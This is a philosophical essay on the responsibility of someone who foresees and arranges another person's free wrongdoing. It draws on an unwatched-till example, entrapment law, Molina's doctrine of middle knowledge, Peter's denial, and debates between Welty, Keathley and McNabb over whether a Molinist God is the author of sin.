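# Responsibility of an arranger who foresees and sets up another's wrongdoing

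## Arrangers, wrongdoers and what responsibility means

An arranger is someone who predicts that another person will do wrong in certain circumstances and brings those circumstances about. The person set up then does the wrong freely. Philosophers, theologians and lawyers disagree about what the arranger is responsible for, because the arranger foresaw the wrong and set it up but did not force it.

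Theologians met the problem because many of them hold both that God governs whatever happens and that people sin freely. Some also hold that God has middle knowledge, meaning that God knew, before deciding what to create, what any free creature would do in any circumstances. A God who knew this and created the circumstances anyway looks like an arranger. Criminal lawyers needed rules for people who contribute to crimes that others commit. *Complicity* (Bazargan-Forward 2017) describes the legal doctrine that a person who intentionally aids or encourages a crime becomes liable for it. Police stings added the problem of entrapment, in which an officer gets someone to commit an offence in order to prosecute them for it. Moral philosophers came to arrangers largely through the debate over free will, where they imagine a manipulator who designs someone's life so that this person will one day commit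 a particular murder. In *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, Todd (2012) asked whether such manipulators could justifiably blame the people they manipulate. He argued that incompatibilism, the view that nobody is morally responsible if earlier causes determine every act, best explains why they could not.

Artificial intelligence makes the problem practical, because it may let ordinary arrangers predict a person's behaviour better than they could from acquaintance and guesswork. Researchers now build "digital twins", language models that answer new questions as a particular person would, based on that person's earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a data set for such twins in which 2,058 US respondents answered 279 personality questions, 85 cognitive questions and several batteries on economic choices. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives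 an average accuracy of 71.7% for one set of twins, which is about 88% of the consistency people show when they take the same test twice. These figures concern questionnaires and experimental tasks, not crimes. The predictions may also not be very specific to the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that a model can have a low average error while its predictions stay close to what it would predict for people in general. An arranger needs an estimate of how a particular person would act in this situation and how the same person would act in others. An employer with reliable estimates of this kind in its scheduling software could become an arranger every time it filled a risky post.

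### The unwatched till

Suppose a manager must staff an unwatched till. She thinks Sam, one of her employees, has an 80% chance of stealing if she puts him there and a 5% chance at any other post. She puts him at the till, and he steals.

In version one she has nobody else to put there. In version two she could post someone else, but she picks Sam because she wants grounds to dismiss him. In version three she has the same purpose and also coaxes him, perhaps by remarking that nobody counts the cash and that the last cashier helped himself every week. (The 80% is her estimate before any coaxing.)

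The manager is an arranger in all three versions because she foresees the theft and brings about the circumstances for it, and Sam still chooses freely. Foresight comes in degrees. A shopkeeper who knows there is a 5% risk that staff will steal is hardly an arranger just for drawing up a rota, while a God with middle knowledge would be certain of the theft. The manager's confidence falls between these two, and no exact percentage separates a known risk from a prediction.

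The definition applies whatever the arranger's motives, and it implies no moral judgment of her. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2017), in *The Concept of Entrapment*, recommend using the word "entrapment" in the same neutral way. They separate the question of whether entrapment occurred from whether it was permissible and whether the person entrapped is culpable.

As for Sam's freedom, Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another’s Free Intentional Action*, lists conditions that are together enough for responsibility for an act. The person directly controls the act, knows what he is doing, grasps its moral significance and is capable of moral feelings such as guilt and indignation. The desires that move him are also his own, not the result of someone's manipulation that bypassed his reasoning. The list leaves open whether control requires the ability to do otherwise or only the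 ability to respond to reasons. Sam, who knows whose money it is and could leave it in the drawer, can meet every condition.

Several other people resemble an arranger without being one. A security consultant who reads Sam's file and puts the risk at 80%, but has no say over the rota, is a mere predictor. A colleague who sees Sam eyeing the drawer and walks on is a bystander. She played no part in putting Sam there, and although her silence may be wrong, she only permits the theft, which means she knowingly fails to prevent a wrong that she neither does nor aims at. If the manager threatened to hurt Sam's brother unless Sam emptied the till, she would be a coercer, and most people would excuse Sam at least in part.

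The manager might also tell Sam that the cash was hers and ask him to carry it to her car, so that he took it without knowing it belonged to someone else. Criminal law covers such cases with the principle of innocent agency, which attributes the unwitting person's act to whoever used him. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Innocent agency* illustrates the principle with the nineteenth-century English case of Michael. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison, called it medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse did not, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The principle attributes the boy's act to the mother. Neither the nurse nor the boy knew about the poison, but in the original case Sam knows that he is stealing, so the manager's part in the theft cannot simply replace his.

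An arranger need not encourage anyone. Hill and colleagues distinguish between deliberately leaving a wallet on the pavement and saying "You could steal that!" to encourage a theft. Posting Sam at the till in version two is like leaving out the wallet, while the coaxing in version three is encouragement. On their definition, the coaxing would be entrapment even though the manager is not a police officer, because she procures the theft by what she says and intends to expose Sam for it.

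### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether the manager is responsible for the theft may be asking whether she caused it, is to blame for it, wronged Sam, or may blame or punish him. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Whether she caused the theft depends on what difference her decision made. Assume that if Sam would steal at another post, he would also steal at the till. Then, given that he stole at the till, the chance that he would have stolen elsewhere too is 0.05 divided by 0.80, or one in sixteen. The chance that posting him elsewhere would have prevented the theft is therefore fifteen in sixteen. These odds are the same in versions one and two because her motives do not affect them. They do not settle whether she caused the theft, because some legal theorists hold that a person can only influence another's free choice, not cause it.

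A person can cause a wrong without being to blame for it. In version one, the manager may have a good enough reason to post Sam, or it may turn out that she ought to have closed the till for the day. Even if she is plainly at fault, it matters exactly what people blame her for. In Blomberg's central case, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, and he reckons that this makes it 80% likely that Omar will kill Mouzone. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does. Blomberg argues that Stringer can be fully to blame for the killing, where "fully" means without excuse and in proportion to the badness he intended and foresaw. Some other philosophers would blame Stringer only for what he told Omar. Others would also blame him for Mouzone's death, or for the fact that Omar killed Mouzone, but would blame only Omar for the act of killing. On the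 corresponding views of the shop case, the manager is to blame for a bad posting, for the missing money, or for the theft itself.

Blomberg's argument concerns an arranger who intends the wrong, so it applies more directly to version two than to version one. He thinks it plausible that people who recklessly or negligently bring about another's wrongdoing are responsible for it too, but less than fully blameworthy. He also notes that an entrapper wants the offence committed and the offender exposed, and that this second aim affects how much the entrapper is to blame.

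The obvious victim of the theft is the shop's owner, but Sam may be a victim too. *Against Jeffrey Howard on Entrapment* (Stanhope 2019) examines Howard's 2016 argument that inducing a person to do wrong wrongs that person. In Stanhope's example, wicked Barry fosters an intention in impressionable Carl to kidnap and torture Leila. If Carl goes through with it, Barry has plainly wronged Leila, and Howard's argument implies that he has also wronged Carl. Howard thought that respecting people's capacity to reason about right and wrong, and to act on their conclusions, means supporting its successful use. He inferred a duty not to foreseeably raise the likelihood that another person culpably does wrong. A manager who raises Sam's chance of stealing from 5% to 80% seems to breach that duty, whether or not she ever dismisses him. But Howard exempted acts that a person has a prior right to do, and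 a manager with nobody else to assign might claim that exemption.

Stanhope replies that people exercise their agency as much when they reason badly about right and wrong as when they reason well. Respect for the capacity to reason about right and wrong would then require such things as a decent education and freedom from indoctrination, and a manager could meet those requirements and still put Sam at the till. The reply weakens Howard's grounds for the duty more than the duty itself, since Stanhope sketches another possible basis for it, that the purpose of the capacity is right action. Even without such a duty, Sam might have other complaints, for instance that the manager deceived him about why he got the post.

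Whether the manager may blame Sam depends on her standing to blame, the right to hold another person to account. In *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, King (2015) imagines that Charlie takes his friend Linus to dinner next door to an excellent ice cream shop, knowing that Linus has a weakness for sweets and is trying to lose weight. After dinner Linus predictably gives in. His family and other friends might rightly hold it against him, but King thinks Charlie may lack the standing to do so, even if he did nothing wrong in choosing the restaurant. By the same reasoning, the manager in version one could be blameless and still lack the standing to blame Sam.

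Yaure (2025) gives standing less weight in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*. Philosophers commonly require that a blamer have a stake in the matter, not be a hypocrite and not be complicit in the wrong. Yaure argues that a breach of these conditions matters only as evidence that the blame is inaccurate or disproportionate. If he is right, the problem with the manager's reproach is that she may misjudge how bad Sam's theft was, and her reproach would be hard to fault if she judged it correctly.

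### Blame is not a fixed sum

King argues that responsibility for wrongdoing is not zero-sum, although people often talk of sharing or shifting blame as if each wrong came with a set quantity. On his view, Charlie can be partly responsible for a lapse for which Linus is wholly responsible, and Sam does not shed whatever blame the manager takes on. Blomberg also allows for this, calling Stringer "fully (but not necessarily solely)" blameworthy and taking Omar to be fully to blame as well. Criminal law does not divide liability either. Bazargan-Forward explains that Anglo-American law treats a proven accomplice as if he had met the conditions of the crime himself, and the US federal statute makes him punishable as a principal, the person who commits the crime.

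Treating blame as a fixed sum also implies, oddly, that Sam becomes less to blame when the manager's plan comes to light, although he knew nothing of it when he opened the drawer and his choice has not changed. If the theft carried 100 units of blame and the manager's plan in version two earned her 40, Sam's blame would fall from 100 to 60. Compensation does work this way, which may be why the idea is tempting. If Sam took £200, the owner can recover £200 in all, so whatever the manager pays reduces what Sam owes.

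Sam may still bear less blame in version three than in version one, because the coaxing might have worn down his resistance or led him to believe that the shop tolerated small thefts. But his excuse would then be the pressure or the false belief, and either would excuse him just as much if it came from a colleague's idle chatter and nobody had planned anything.

The manager's blame can also be reduced for reasons that don't depend on Sam's blame. Bazargan-Forward allows that someone who acts through another person may act less wrongly than the one who does the deed, because the wrong is less probable when she acts. When the manager posts Sam, the chance of a theft is 80%, and by the time Sam has his hand in the drawer, it is close to certain. If that difference lowers her blame, it would lower it by the same amount even if Sam bore no blame at all.

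## How a God with middle knowledge arranges free acts

Luis de Molina (1535–1600), a Spanish Jesuit who taught theology in Portugal, used the idea of middle knowledge to explain how God could plan a world in which people act freely. Jesuits at Coimbra and Évora were teaching the doctrine by the mid-1560s, and Pedro da Fonseca, another Jesuit, also claimed to have originated it. Molina was the first to print it (Andersen, *Middle Knowledge*, 2023). It appeared in his *Concordia* (Lisbon, 1588), which tried to reconcile free choice with God's grace, foreknowledge and control of events. Philosophers still dispute whether such knowledge is possible.

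Fischer (2009) explains in *More on Molinism* that Molina's followers, the Molinists, count an act as free only if earlier causes do not determine it and the person is free to do otherwise. God therefore has to plan free acts by choosing the situations in which people act, not by causing the acts.

### The order of God's knowledge

Molinists arrange God's knowledge in steps ordered by dependence, not time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* illustrates this with arithmetic. Knowing that one plus one equals two depends on grasping what "one" and "plus" mean, but God has always known the sum. Rubio's *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument* (2024) follows the Molinist philosopher Thomas Flint in setting out four steps.

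God first knows every necessary truth, and with it everything that is possible. Molinists call this natural knowledge. It includes the fact that the apostle Peter, if asked whether he knew Jesus, could freely say either yes or no, but not which answer he would give.

Middle knowledge is God's knowledge of counterfactuals of freedom, which are statements of the form "if this person were in these circumstances, they would freely do this". In *Molinism and free will*, the philosopher Craig stresses that the circumstances must be fully specified and must leave the person free. If the description is too loose, there may be no fact about what the person would do.

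In the third step, God decides what to create, including the people, their circumstances and whatever God will do among them. The last step is knowledge of what will actually happen, which Molinists call free knowledge because it depends on God's free decision. God deduces this knowledge. If Peter would deny Jesus in certain circumstances, and God has decided to bring those circumstances about, then Peter will deny Jesus.

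The order matters because knowledge of the actual future would come too late to help God plan. Fischer points out that a God who knew only what people will do would have to take their acts as given. With middle knowledge, God can compare what people would do under different plans before choosing one.

### Why God does not choose the counterfactuals

Molina's main opponents were Dominican theologians led by Domingo Báñez. Brüntrup and Schneider, in *How Molinists Can Have Their Cake and Eat It Too*, describe the Dominican view as holding that God moves people's wills in advance to the choices they make, and knows the choices by knowing this. God would then settle which statements about free acts are true. Molinists think this abolishes freedom, because if God made it true that Peter would deny Jesus, Peter would not be choosing. Plantinga (1981), in *Reply to the Basingers on Divine Omnipotence*,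 makes the same point about Eve. She might freely take the apple, but God cannot cause her to take it freely, because if God causes her to take it, she does not take it freely.

On Molina's account, the counterfactuals are already true or false, and God cannot change them. They are not necessary truths like those of arithmetic, since Peter could choose either way. Molina held that God's middle knowledge would have been different if Peter had been going to choose differently. But that knowledge does not depend on Peter's existence, and the counterfactual about him could be true even if God never created him.

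The counterfactuals limit what God can create. A possible world is a complete way that things could be. Suppose God considers three complete sets of circumstances, and in each one someone asks Peter one question, which he could answer honestly or with a lie. That makes six possible worlds. Peter would in fact give only one answer in each set of circumstances, so only three of the six worlds are feasible, meaning that God could bring them about and leave Peter free. The feasible proportion shrinks quickly as choices accumulate. Ten yes-or-no choices can go 1,024 ways, but if God's own contribution is fixed, only one of these is feasible.

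Perhaps Peter would lie in all three sets of circumstances. It would then be possible for him to be honest in each of them, but not feasible in any. Plantinga used this idea to answer philosophers who argue that the existence of evil contradicts the existence of a good and almighty God. He agrees that for every free creature there is a possible world in which it never does wrong, but he suggests that perhaps no world in which free creatures always do right is feasible. He claims only that this is possible, which is enough to rebut the charge of contradiction, and adds that he knows of no reason to think it true.

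The number of feasible worlds affects how closely God resembles the manager in version one of the shop case, who had nobody else to post. Rubio argues that the counterfactuals could have left God with very few worlds to choose from, or with a great many that differed only in details such as the number of stars. Molinists have usually replied to such worries that God could always create nothing, much as the manager could close the till. Rubio questions this reply, because if it were true that "if God exists, Eve would eat the apple", God would have to create Eve and an apple. Molinists may have to hold that counterfactuals with conditions as minimal as God's existence are never true before God decides what to create.

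### Peter's denial

In Matthew's gospel, Jesus tells Peter that Peter will deny him three times before the cock crows. Peter insists that he would rather die. After Jesus is arrested, Peter follows him to the high priest's courtyard, where people say that Peter was one of Jesus's companions. Peter denies it three times, the cock crows, and he goes out and weeps.

The counterfactual is "If Peter were in C, he would freely deny knowing Jesus". C is the whole history of the world up to the moment of the question, including the warning, the arrest and the questioner's words. Strictly, there are three counterfactuals, because the circumstances of the second question include the first denial, and the circumstances of the third include both earlier denials.

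God creates Peter, keeps him in existence, gives him the power to choose and warns him through Jesus. But other people's free acts also help produce C, the circumstances in which Peter denies Jesus. Judas's betrayal led to the arrest, and a servant girl who could have kept quiet asked the first question. God could include these acts in the plan only by knowing what Judas and the girl would freely do in their own circumstances. Peter's denial therefore depends on a long series of other people's choices, each of which God foresaw in the same way.

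Peter chooses his answers, and with everything in C in place, he could have said at each of the three questions that he knew Jesus. If he had been going to say so, God would have known a different counterfactual, and Jesus would presumably not have made the prediction. Brüntrup and Schneider call this counterfactual power over God's knowledge. They distinguish it from causal power, since Peter cannot change what God knew. Fischer objects that none of this proves Peter free, because a Molinist assumes that Peter can be free although God already knows what he will do, and needs a separate argument to show it.

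The warning complicates the prediction because it becomes one of the circumstances in which Peter acts. After hearing it, he might have stayed away from the courtyard, or gone there determined to tell the truth. *Prophecy Without Middle Knowledge* argues that to decide what to say to Peter, God therefore needs to know what would happen if God said one thing or another, not only that Peter will deny Jesus. The manager would face the same difficulty if she told Sam that she expected him to steal, because her 80% estimate was for the case in which he had not been told.

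Open theists, who deny that God knows every future free act, explain the prediction differently. According to ReKnew's *How do you respond to Matthew 26:36* (2008), Peter's earlier free choices had hardened his character until he was certain to act like a coward in such a situation. God knew his character perfectly and predicted the denial from it. Peter had formed that character freely, but by the time he was questioned he could no longer avoid the denial. On this reading, God's prediction is like the manager's judgment of Sam, but certain. On Molina's reading, Peter could still have told the truth in the courtyard, so even complete knowledge of his character might not have revealed what he would do.

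### Strong and weak actualization

Plantinga introduced two terms to separate God's part in such events from the creature's. God strongly actualizes an event by causally determining it, and weakly actualizes an event by placing a creature in circumstances where it will freely bring the event about.

ReKnew suggests that God may have intervened to make the cock crow immediately after Peter's third denial. If so, God strongly actualized the crowing and weakly actualized the denial. Under the definition in *A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense*, God strongly actualizes a state of affairs only if God causes both it and every contingent part of it. The denial is a contingent part of "the cock crows just after Peter's third denial", and God did not cause the denial. God therefore only weakly actualized the combination, even if God timed the crowing exactly.

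*Plantinga on 'Felix Culpa'* explains that God can only weakly actualize a whole world that contains free creatures, because which world becomes actual depends partly on what God causes and partly on facts outside God's control.

Someone who weakly actualizes a wrong while knowing the result is its arranger. The term means that they determined the act, whether or not they are to blame for it. It also applies to good acts, such as Peter's later preaching, for which believers readily give God credit.

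### Molina's reasons for denying that God causes sin

Molina's God places people in circumstances and also helps cause what they do there. *Introduction to the Problem of Free Will and Divine Causality* says that Jesuits and Dominicans agreed on general concurrence, the doctrine that whenever a creature brings something about, God also brings it about directly. Craig emphasizes in *Divine Concurrence* that God actively causes the effect rather than passively consenting to it. When Peter said that he did not know Jesus, God helped produce the act of saying it. The manager has no comparable role in the theft, since she does not help move Sam's hand.

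Molina rejected the view of Durandus, a medieval theologian, that God keeps creatures and their powers in existence and lets them act by themselves. Accepting it would have avoided the difficulty, but Molina thought that anything that needs God's support to go on existing needs it even more to begin. He also rejected the opposite view, that God does everything and so fire, for example, does not really heat. In the Spanish translation of his book, *Concordia del libre arbitrio* (2007), he objects that nobody would then deserve praise or blame for anything.

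Molina himself holds that God acts with creatures and not on them. In Disputation 26 of the *Concordia*, which Alfred Freddoso translated into English, he contrasts this view with Thomas Aquinas's comparison of God to a craftsman directing an axe. An axe cannot cut until somebody moves it, but fire heats water without any push from God. God's contribution is general in that it does not favour one kind of result over another, and the creature directs it.

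Molina compares God's part in a creature's act to the sun's part in reproduction. Following Aristotle, he believed that the sun helps animals to reproduce. The sun and a horse together produce a horse, but if a lion took the horse's place while the sun did exactly the same, the offspring would be a lion. The parent animal therefore determines what kind of animal is born. In the same way, Peter determines that his act is a denial and not a confession. Molina adds that the whole act comes from both God and the creature, though neither is its complete cause, just as two men dragging a boat each contribute to the whole movement.

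One objection is that if the whole act comes from God, whatever makes it a denial must come from God too. Molina answers this in Disputation 32, *The reason is explained why it is not God but created free choice*. He concedes that God helps produce every feature of the act, including those that make it a denial, but he denies that God's help explains why the act has those features instead of others, since the same help would have served for a confession.

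He then argues that a fault exists only in relation to a cause that departs from the standard it ought to follow. Peter broke a rule when he used his power of speech to lie, but God broke none by supporting that power. So God is a cause of the sinful act but not of its sinfulness. An appendix, *Disputation 27*, gives examples of acts that could stay the same while their morality changed. A man's consent to killing someone might be sinful, but the same act of consent could have been good in a just war. The act's existence therefore does not make it evil, and God can support its existence without being responsible for the evil.

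Molina also separates permitting a sin from willing it. God neither moves Peter to deny Jesus nor wants him to, and "only permits it". Here Molina cites the Council of Trent, which defined Catholic doctrine against the Protestants in the sixteenth century. This permission still includes active help, because God continues to provide general concurrence while Peter speaks.

In Disputation 32 Molina compares God to a swordmaker, whom people do not blame for what buyers do with his swords, since a sword can serve good purposes or bad ones. Molina recognizes that people do blame a swordmaker who hands a sword to someone he knows will probably misuse it, and that God knows exactly who will misuse the power to act. He replies that natural law requires people to care for their neighbours, to prevent their sins where they suitably can, and not to cooperate in them, but that God is under no such law.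 As Lord of all, God may justly test free creatures, so that those who choose well earn eternal life with the help of grace and those who choose badly receive just punishment. A person who fails to prevent something is responsible for it only if he had a duty to prevent it, as a sailor has a duty to prevent a shipwreck.

This reply would not help the manager, because she has the duties that Molina says God lacks. By Molina's standard, she can be criticized for putting Sam at the till when she could easily have put someone else there, even if Sam alone is the thief.

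### God's choice of circumstances

Molina's comparison with the sun explains how God could help with an act without deciding what kind of act it is. But unlike the sun, which does not choose which animals to shine on, God chose to put Peter in that courtyard. The swordmaker objection also concerns only God's failure to withdraw support from people about to sin. It does not cover the earlier decision to create them and put them where they would sin, when other feasible worlds may have been available.

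God also differs from someone who merely foresees a wrong. According to *Molinism and divine prophecy of free actions*, if God created a world partly because Peter would deny Jesus in it, then God's decision, made for that reason, seems to logically guarantee the denial. God need not have caused the denial, since the guarantee depends on what Peter would freely do. But God knew before deciding that the choice of circumstances would settle whether Peter denied Jesus.

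In Molina's example of the just war, the same act of consent can be good or evil depending on the circumstances. If so, a God who selects the circumstances helps to settle whether the act will be a sin. Molina can answer that the killer knows there is no just war and consents anyway, as Peter knew whom he was denying. That explains why both men are guilty, but it doesn't explain why God chose circumstances in which they would be guilty.

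Molina's remaining defence is that God has no duty to prevent sin. But someone with no duty to prevent a harm may still be wrong to set it up. A passer-by might have no duty to rescue a stranger from a frozen lake, but she would do wrong by directing him onto ice that she knew would break. Peter's case differs because it involves his free choice, whereas the ice breaks without choosing to, and because God may have had good reasons for the whole plan. Molinists and their critics disagree about whether those differences are enough. One critic, the philosopher Greg Welty, argues that Molinism leaves God as open as Calvinism does to the charge of being the author of sin, the one to blame for the sin itself.

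## The argument that this God is the author of sin, and the replies

Calvinists, Protestants who follow the sixteenth-century reformer John Calvin, hold that God ordains everything that happens. Many add that God does this by determining every event, including human choices, so that nobody could have chosen otherwise. Molinists have long objected that such a God would be the author of sin. Welty (2016), in *Molinist Gunslingers*, replied that if this is a good objection to Calvinism, it is an equally good one to Molinism.

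One of Welty's targets was Kenneth Keathley, a Molinist theologian who teaches at the same Baptist seminary in North Carolina. Both men have signed a statement of faith that denies that God is the "author or approver of sin", so neither is arguing that God is to blame for sin. Keathley (2018), in *Molinist Gunslingers Redux*, accepts part of Welty's case. He claims no moral advantage over those Calvinists who affirm, with the seventeenth-century Westminster Confession, that God ordains whatever happens without being the author of sin, and who leave it a mystery how both can be true. But he disputes what Welty says about Calvinists who do think that God determines sins.

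### Two guns

*Super Mario Strikes Back* (McNabb, 2018) sets out that part of Welty's case in two premises and a conclusion. A sufficient cause is one that guarantees its effect.

1. If God's causation in Molinism is sufficiently like sufficient causation, then Molinism inherits all of Calvinism's liabilities over the authorship of sin, responsibility and blame.
2. God's causation in Molinism is sufficiently like sufficient causation.
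3. So Molinism inherits those liabilities.

If Calvinism has no such liabilities, Molinism does not inherit any, so Welty can accept the whole argument without thinking that God is to blame for anything.

He supports the second premise with two imaginary murders. In one, a gunman shoots and kills an innocent person with an ordinary gun. Pulling the trigger is not enough by itself to kill her, because the gunman also relies on the laws of nature to carry the bullet to her. Those laws could have been different and he had no say in them, but nobody thinks that this makes him any less a murderer.

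In the other, the gun creates and fires a Bullet Bill, a living bullet from the Super Mario video games. Welty supposes that each Bullet Bill is a person with the freedom that Molinists believe in, so it could fly off without hurting anyone. The gunman knows the relevant counterfactuals of freedom, namely that if he pulls the trigger now, Bullet Bill A will freely kill Angie, and that the next two pulls will create B and C, who will freely kill Beth and Caroline. He pulls it three times. Welty sees no reason to think that the bullets' guilt makes the gunman any less responsible than an ordinary murderer.

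The gunman has the same aim in both cases, and the victim dies in both. He relies on the laws of nature with the ordinary gun and on the counterfactuals of freedom with the other, and he chose neither. The difference is that the second gun is a person who could have refrained. If the gunman is equally responsible in both cases, an arranger cannot escape responsibility merely because the person set up acted freely.

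In *Calvinism and the Problem of Evil*, a review of the book containing Welty's chapter, Turner (2018) objects that the two kinds of God would bear different sorts of responsibility. A determining God strongly actualizes a sin, while a Molinist God only weakly actualizes it, and Turner infers that the Molinist God's responsibility is indirect and weak. Turner is right that it is indirect, but the gunman with the Bullet Bills also only weakly actualizes the deaths, and his responsibility is not weak. Turner would have to say that the gunman is less guilty than an ordinary murderer, or find some other difference between the gunman and God.

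Turner's argument about the sinners is better. He says that if God determines what people do, they are not responsible for their sins, and God is the only plausible candidate for responsibility. The gun cases fit this, since the ordinary bullet is innocent and Bullet Bill is guilty. Molinism may therefore explain better than determinism why Peter deserves blame for denying Jesus. That would be an advantage, but it would not reduce any responsibility God has.

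### Responsible for the fact, or to blame for it

People who argue over the "author of sin" often do not say what they mean by it. Anderson (2018), in *How Biblical is Molinism? (Part 4)*, considers eight possible meanings. Anderson, who defends determinism, points out that several fit Molinism just as well, because on both views God decrees that creatures will sin and acts in a way that ensures it. Other meanings, such as "God determines that creatures sin", distinguish the two views but restate what determinists believe without showing what is wrong with it.

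Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American Calvinist, had already distinguished between the doer of a sin and its "disposer and orderer". He thought God was only the disposer. The distinction leaves open whether a disposer of sin is to blame.

Suppose the manager's shop is the only pharmacy open during a flood, and Sam is the only person who can work the till. She puts him on it, and he steals £200 while selling people their insulin. She is responsible for the fact that a theft occurred, because she knew it was likely and could have prevented it by closing. But she is not culpable, because she had a good enough reason to stay open. Likewise, to show that God is culpable for a sin, a critic must show that God had a bad aim or lacked an adequate reason, not just that God knowingly settled that the sin would happen.

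Welty's gun cases support his claim that the Molinist model makes God "responsible for the fact that sin comes to pass". The gunman knowingly settles that Angie will die at Bullet Bill's hands, and a Molinist God knowingly settles that Peter will deny Jesus. The cases do not show that God is culpable, because the gunman is guilty partly because he wants three innocent women dead and has no justification for killing them, which may not be true of God. Welty's first premise also mentions blame. On that point, he can fairly say that a reason good enough to clear a Molinist God might also clear a determining one, but the gun cases do not show whether God has such a reason.

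### Keathley's reply about intentions

Keathley agrees that both gunmen are guilty of murder but denies that God is like either of them. He argues that in Molinism the intention to sin originates in the sinner, whereas a determining God implants it. He compares this to the legal difference between a sting and entrapment. He also argues that God does not share the sinner's intention.

God cannot be cleared just because the sinner's intention originates in the sinner. Bullet Bill's intention to kill originates in Bullet Bill, yet Keathley still holds the gunman guilty and likens him to someone who hires a hit man. So the reply depends on God's having a different aim from the gunman's. But Calvinists also say that God's aim is different. Keathley quotes the Calvinist philosopher Paul Helm, who holds that God ordains evil without intending it "as evil". If a good aim clears the Molinist God,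 it seems to clear Helm's God as well, and Keathley has not shown that Molinism answers the charge better than Calvinism does.

He might combine the two points. A determining God who wants a murder to happen for some good end has to produce the murderer's hatred, while a Molinist God finds that the hatred would arise and plans around it. If producing an evil will is itself wrong, this difference favours Molinism. The advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because the Molinist God could have created somebody else, or put the murderer where the hatred would never arise.

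The other difficulty is how different God's aim must be from a murderer's. Keathley says that God does not create Bullet Bill "merely in order that he commit the murder". But few murderers kill merely for the sake of killing. Suppose the gunman fires at Angie because she has left her fortune to a hospital, where it will save fifty lives. Most people would still call him a murderer, even though his further purpose is good.

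Now suppose fifty miners are stuck underground and only a Bullet Bill can break through the rock. The gunman knows that this one will free the miners and then kill Angie. He fires it to save the miners. Her death does nothing to help the rescue, and he would be glad if Bullet Bill spared her. Many people would hesitate to call him a murderer, though they would want to know whether he had a more peaceful one and whether he tried to warn her.

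In both the hospital and the mine, the gunman has the same foresight, fifty lives are saved, and Angie dies. The murder is part of how he saves people in the hospital case, but not in the mine. Philosophers disagree about how much this difference matters, but it shows that Keathley needs to say what part the sin plays in God's plan, as well as what good further purpose God has.

Not all of his own biblical examples are like the mine case. He cites the end of Genesis, where Joseph tells the brothers who sold him into slavery that God meant it for good. The sale brought Joseph to Egypt, where he later saved many people from famine. God seems to have achieved his good purpose through the brothers' crime, as the hospital gets its money through Angie's murder.

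Keathley also imagines an executioner who secretly enjoys killing. He argues that the man's malice does not taint the state's just cause in executing a terrible criminal. This seems right for anyone who accepts the death penalty. But the execution would then be just whoever carried it out, while selling a brother into slavery is wrong whoever does it. The example therefore shows that God could use a wicked person to do something right, but not that God could rightly arrange for someone to do wrong.

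### Coventry

Keathley uses an example from the Second World War to show that someone can permit an evil for good reasons. He writes that, according to some historians, the British had broken German codes and knew that the Germans planned to bomb Coventry. Churchill reportedly let the raid go ahead because defending the city would have shown the Germans that their codes were no longer secret.

The evidence is heavily against this story. Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, writes that on 12 November 1940 decoded messages revealed that a big raid was coming but not where. Air Intelligence gave Churchill five possible targets, all in London or the south-east. A captured pilot had named Coventry and Birmingham, but analysts doubted him because later information pointed to London. On the afternoon of the 14th, Churchill was leaving for a weekend in the country when he read the latest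 intelligence. He turned back because he expected an attack on the capital, and spent the night on the Air Ministry roof waiting for it. When German radio beams showed that the target was Coventry, the Air Ministry sent bombers against the Germans' airfields, kept fighters over the city and brought in fire engines from the surrounding area, but the raid killed 507 civilians.

McIver's *Myth* (2002) traces the story to three books, beginning with *The Ultra Secret* by former RAF officer F. W. Winterbotham. The Week's *History detective* reports testimony from codebreakers that they failed to break the relevant cipher that day.

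Keathley could keep the example as fiction, since a made-up case can still make a moral point. But the Churchill of the legend only permits the raid. He doesn't send the bombers or choose their target, so he is not an arranger. He would be one if he leaked a false report that Coventry was undefended and full of aircraft factories, knowing that this would draw the bombers away from a port crowded with troops. He might still be justified, but he could not say that he had merely let the raid happen. A Molinist God, who chooses the sinner's circumstances, is closer to the Churchill who leaks the report.

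Keathley insists that in Molinism "permit" has its dictionary meaning, "to allow". This describes God's attitude to a sin once the sinner is in place, but not how the sinner got there. Keathley says that Molinists and Calvinists both confess a mystery about why God created this world knowing what evil it would contain, yet that is the question an arranger has to answer. He may be right to trust that God has a good reason, but he doesn't say what it is.

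### The happy fault

McNabb concedes that Welty's argument is sound and even says that God needs to be the author of sin. He means this in Edwards's sense, that God disposes and orders sin, and he does not think that God is to blame for it. He defends God by offering a reason for what God arranged, as the manager in the flood does when she admits that she arranged things and says that it was worth it.

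The idea comes from a hymn that Catholics sing at Easter, which calls Adam's sin a "happy fault" (*felix culpa*) because it earned humanity so great a redeemer. In 2004 Plantinga turned this idea into a theodicy. Echavarría's *O Felix Culpa!* (2023) distinguishes a theodicy, which offers God's actual reason for permitting evil, from a defence, which offers only a consistent story in which both God and evil exist.

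Plantinga's theodicy supposes that God wanted to create one of the best possible worlds. Christians believe that God became human in Jesus (the Incarnation) and that Jesus's death reconciled sinners with God (the Atonement). Haywood reports in *O Felix Culpa … Christus Resurréxit* that Plantinga counts both as infinite goods and thinks that any world without them would be less good. But there can be no Atonement without sin. On this view, all of the best worlds therefore contain sin, and God permits it because it makes the Atonement possible.

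McNabb adds that in the best worlds people must also sin and repent freely. He compares two love stories. In one, a man lets his lover leave him and does everything he can to persuade her to come back, and eventually she does. In the other, he forces her to leave and then makes it impossible for her not to return. McNabb thinks the first story is plainly better, and that only a God who leaves people free could bring it about. He also compares two Super Mario games and prefers the one the player could lose. If he is right, Molinists, unlike determinists, can use the happy fault theodicy in its best form.

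His comparison with the game explains the player's responsibility better than the designer's. A Molinist God is like a designer who knows how every player would do in every possible version, and decides which version to release and who will play it. Someone who wins still deserves credit for playing well. But the designer chose a version that some people would lose, when other versions might have let them win.

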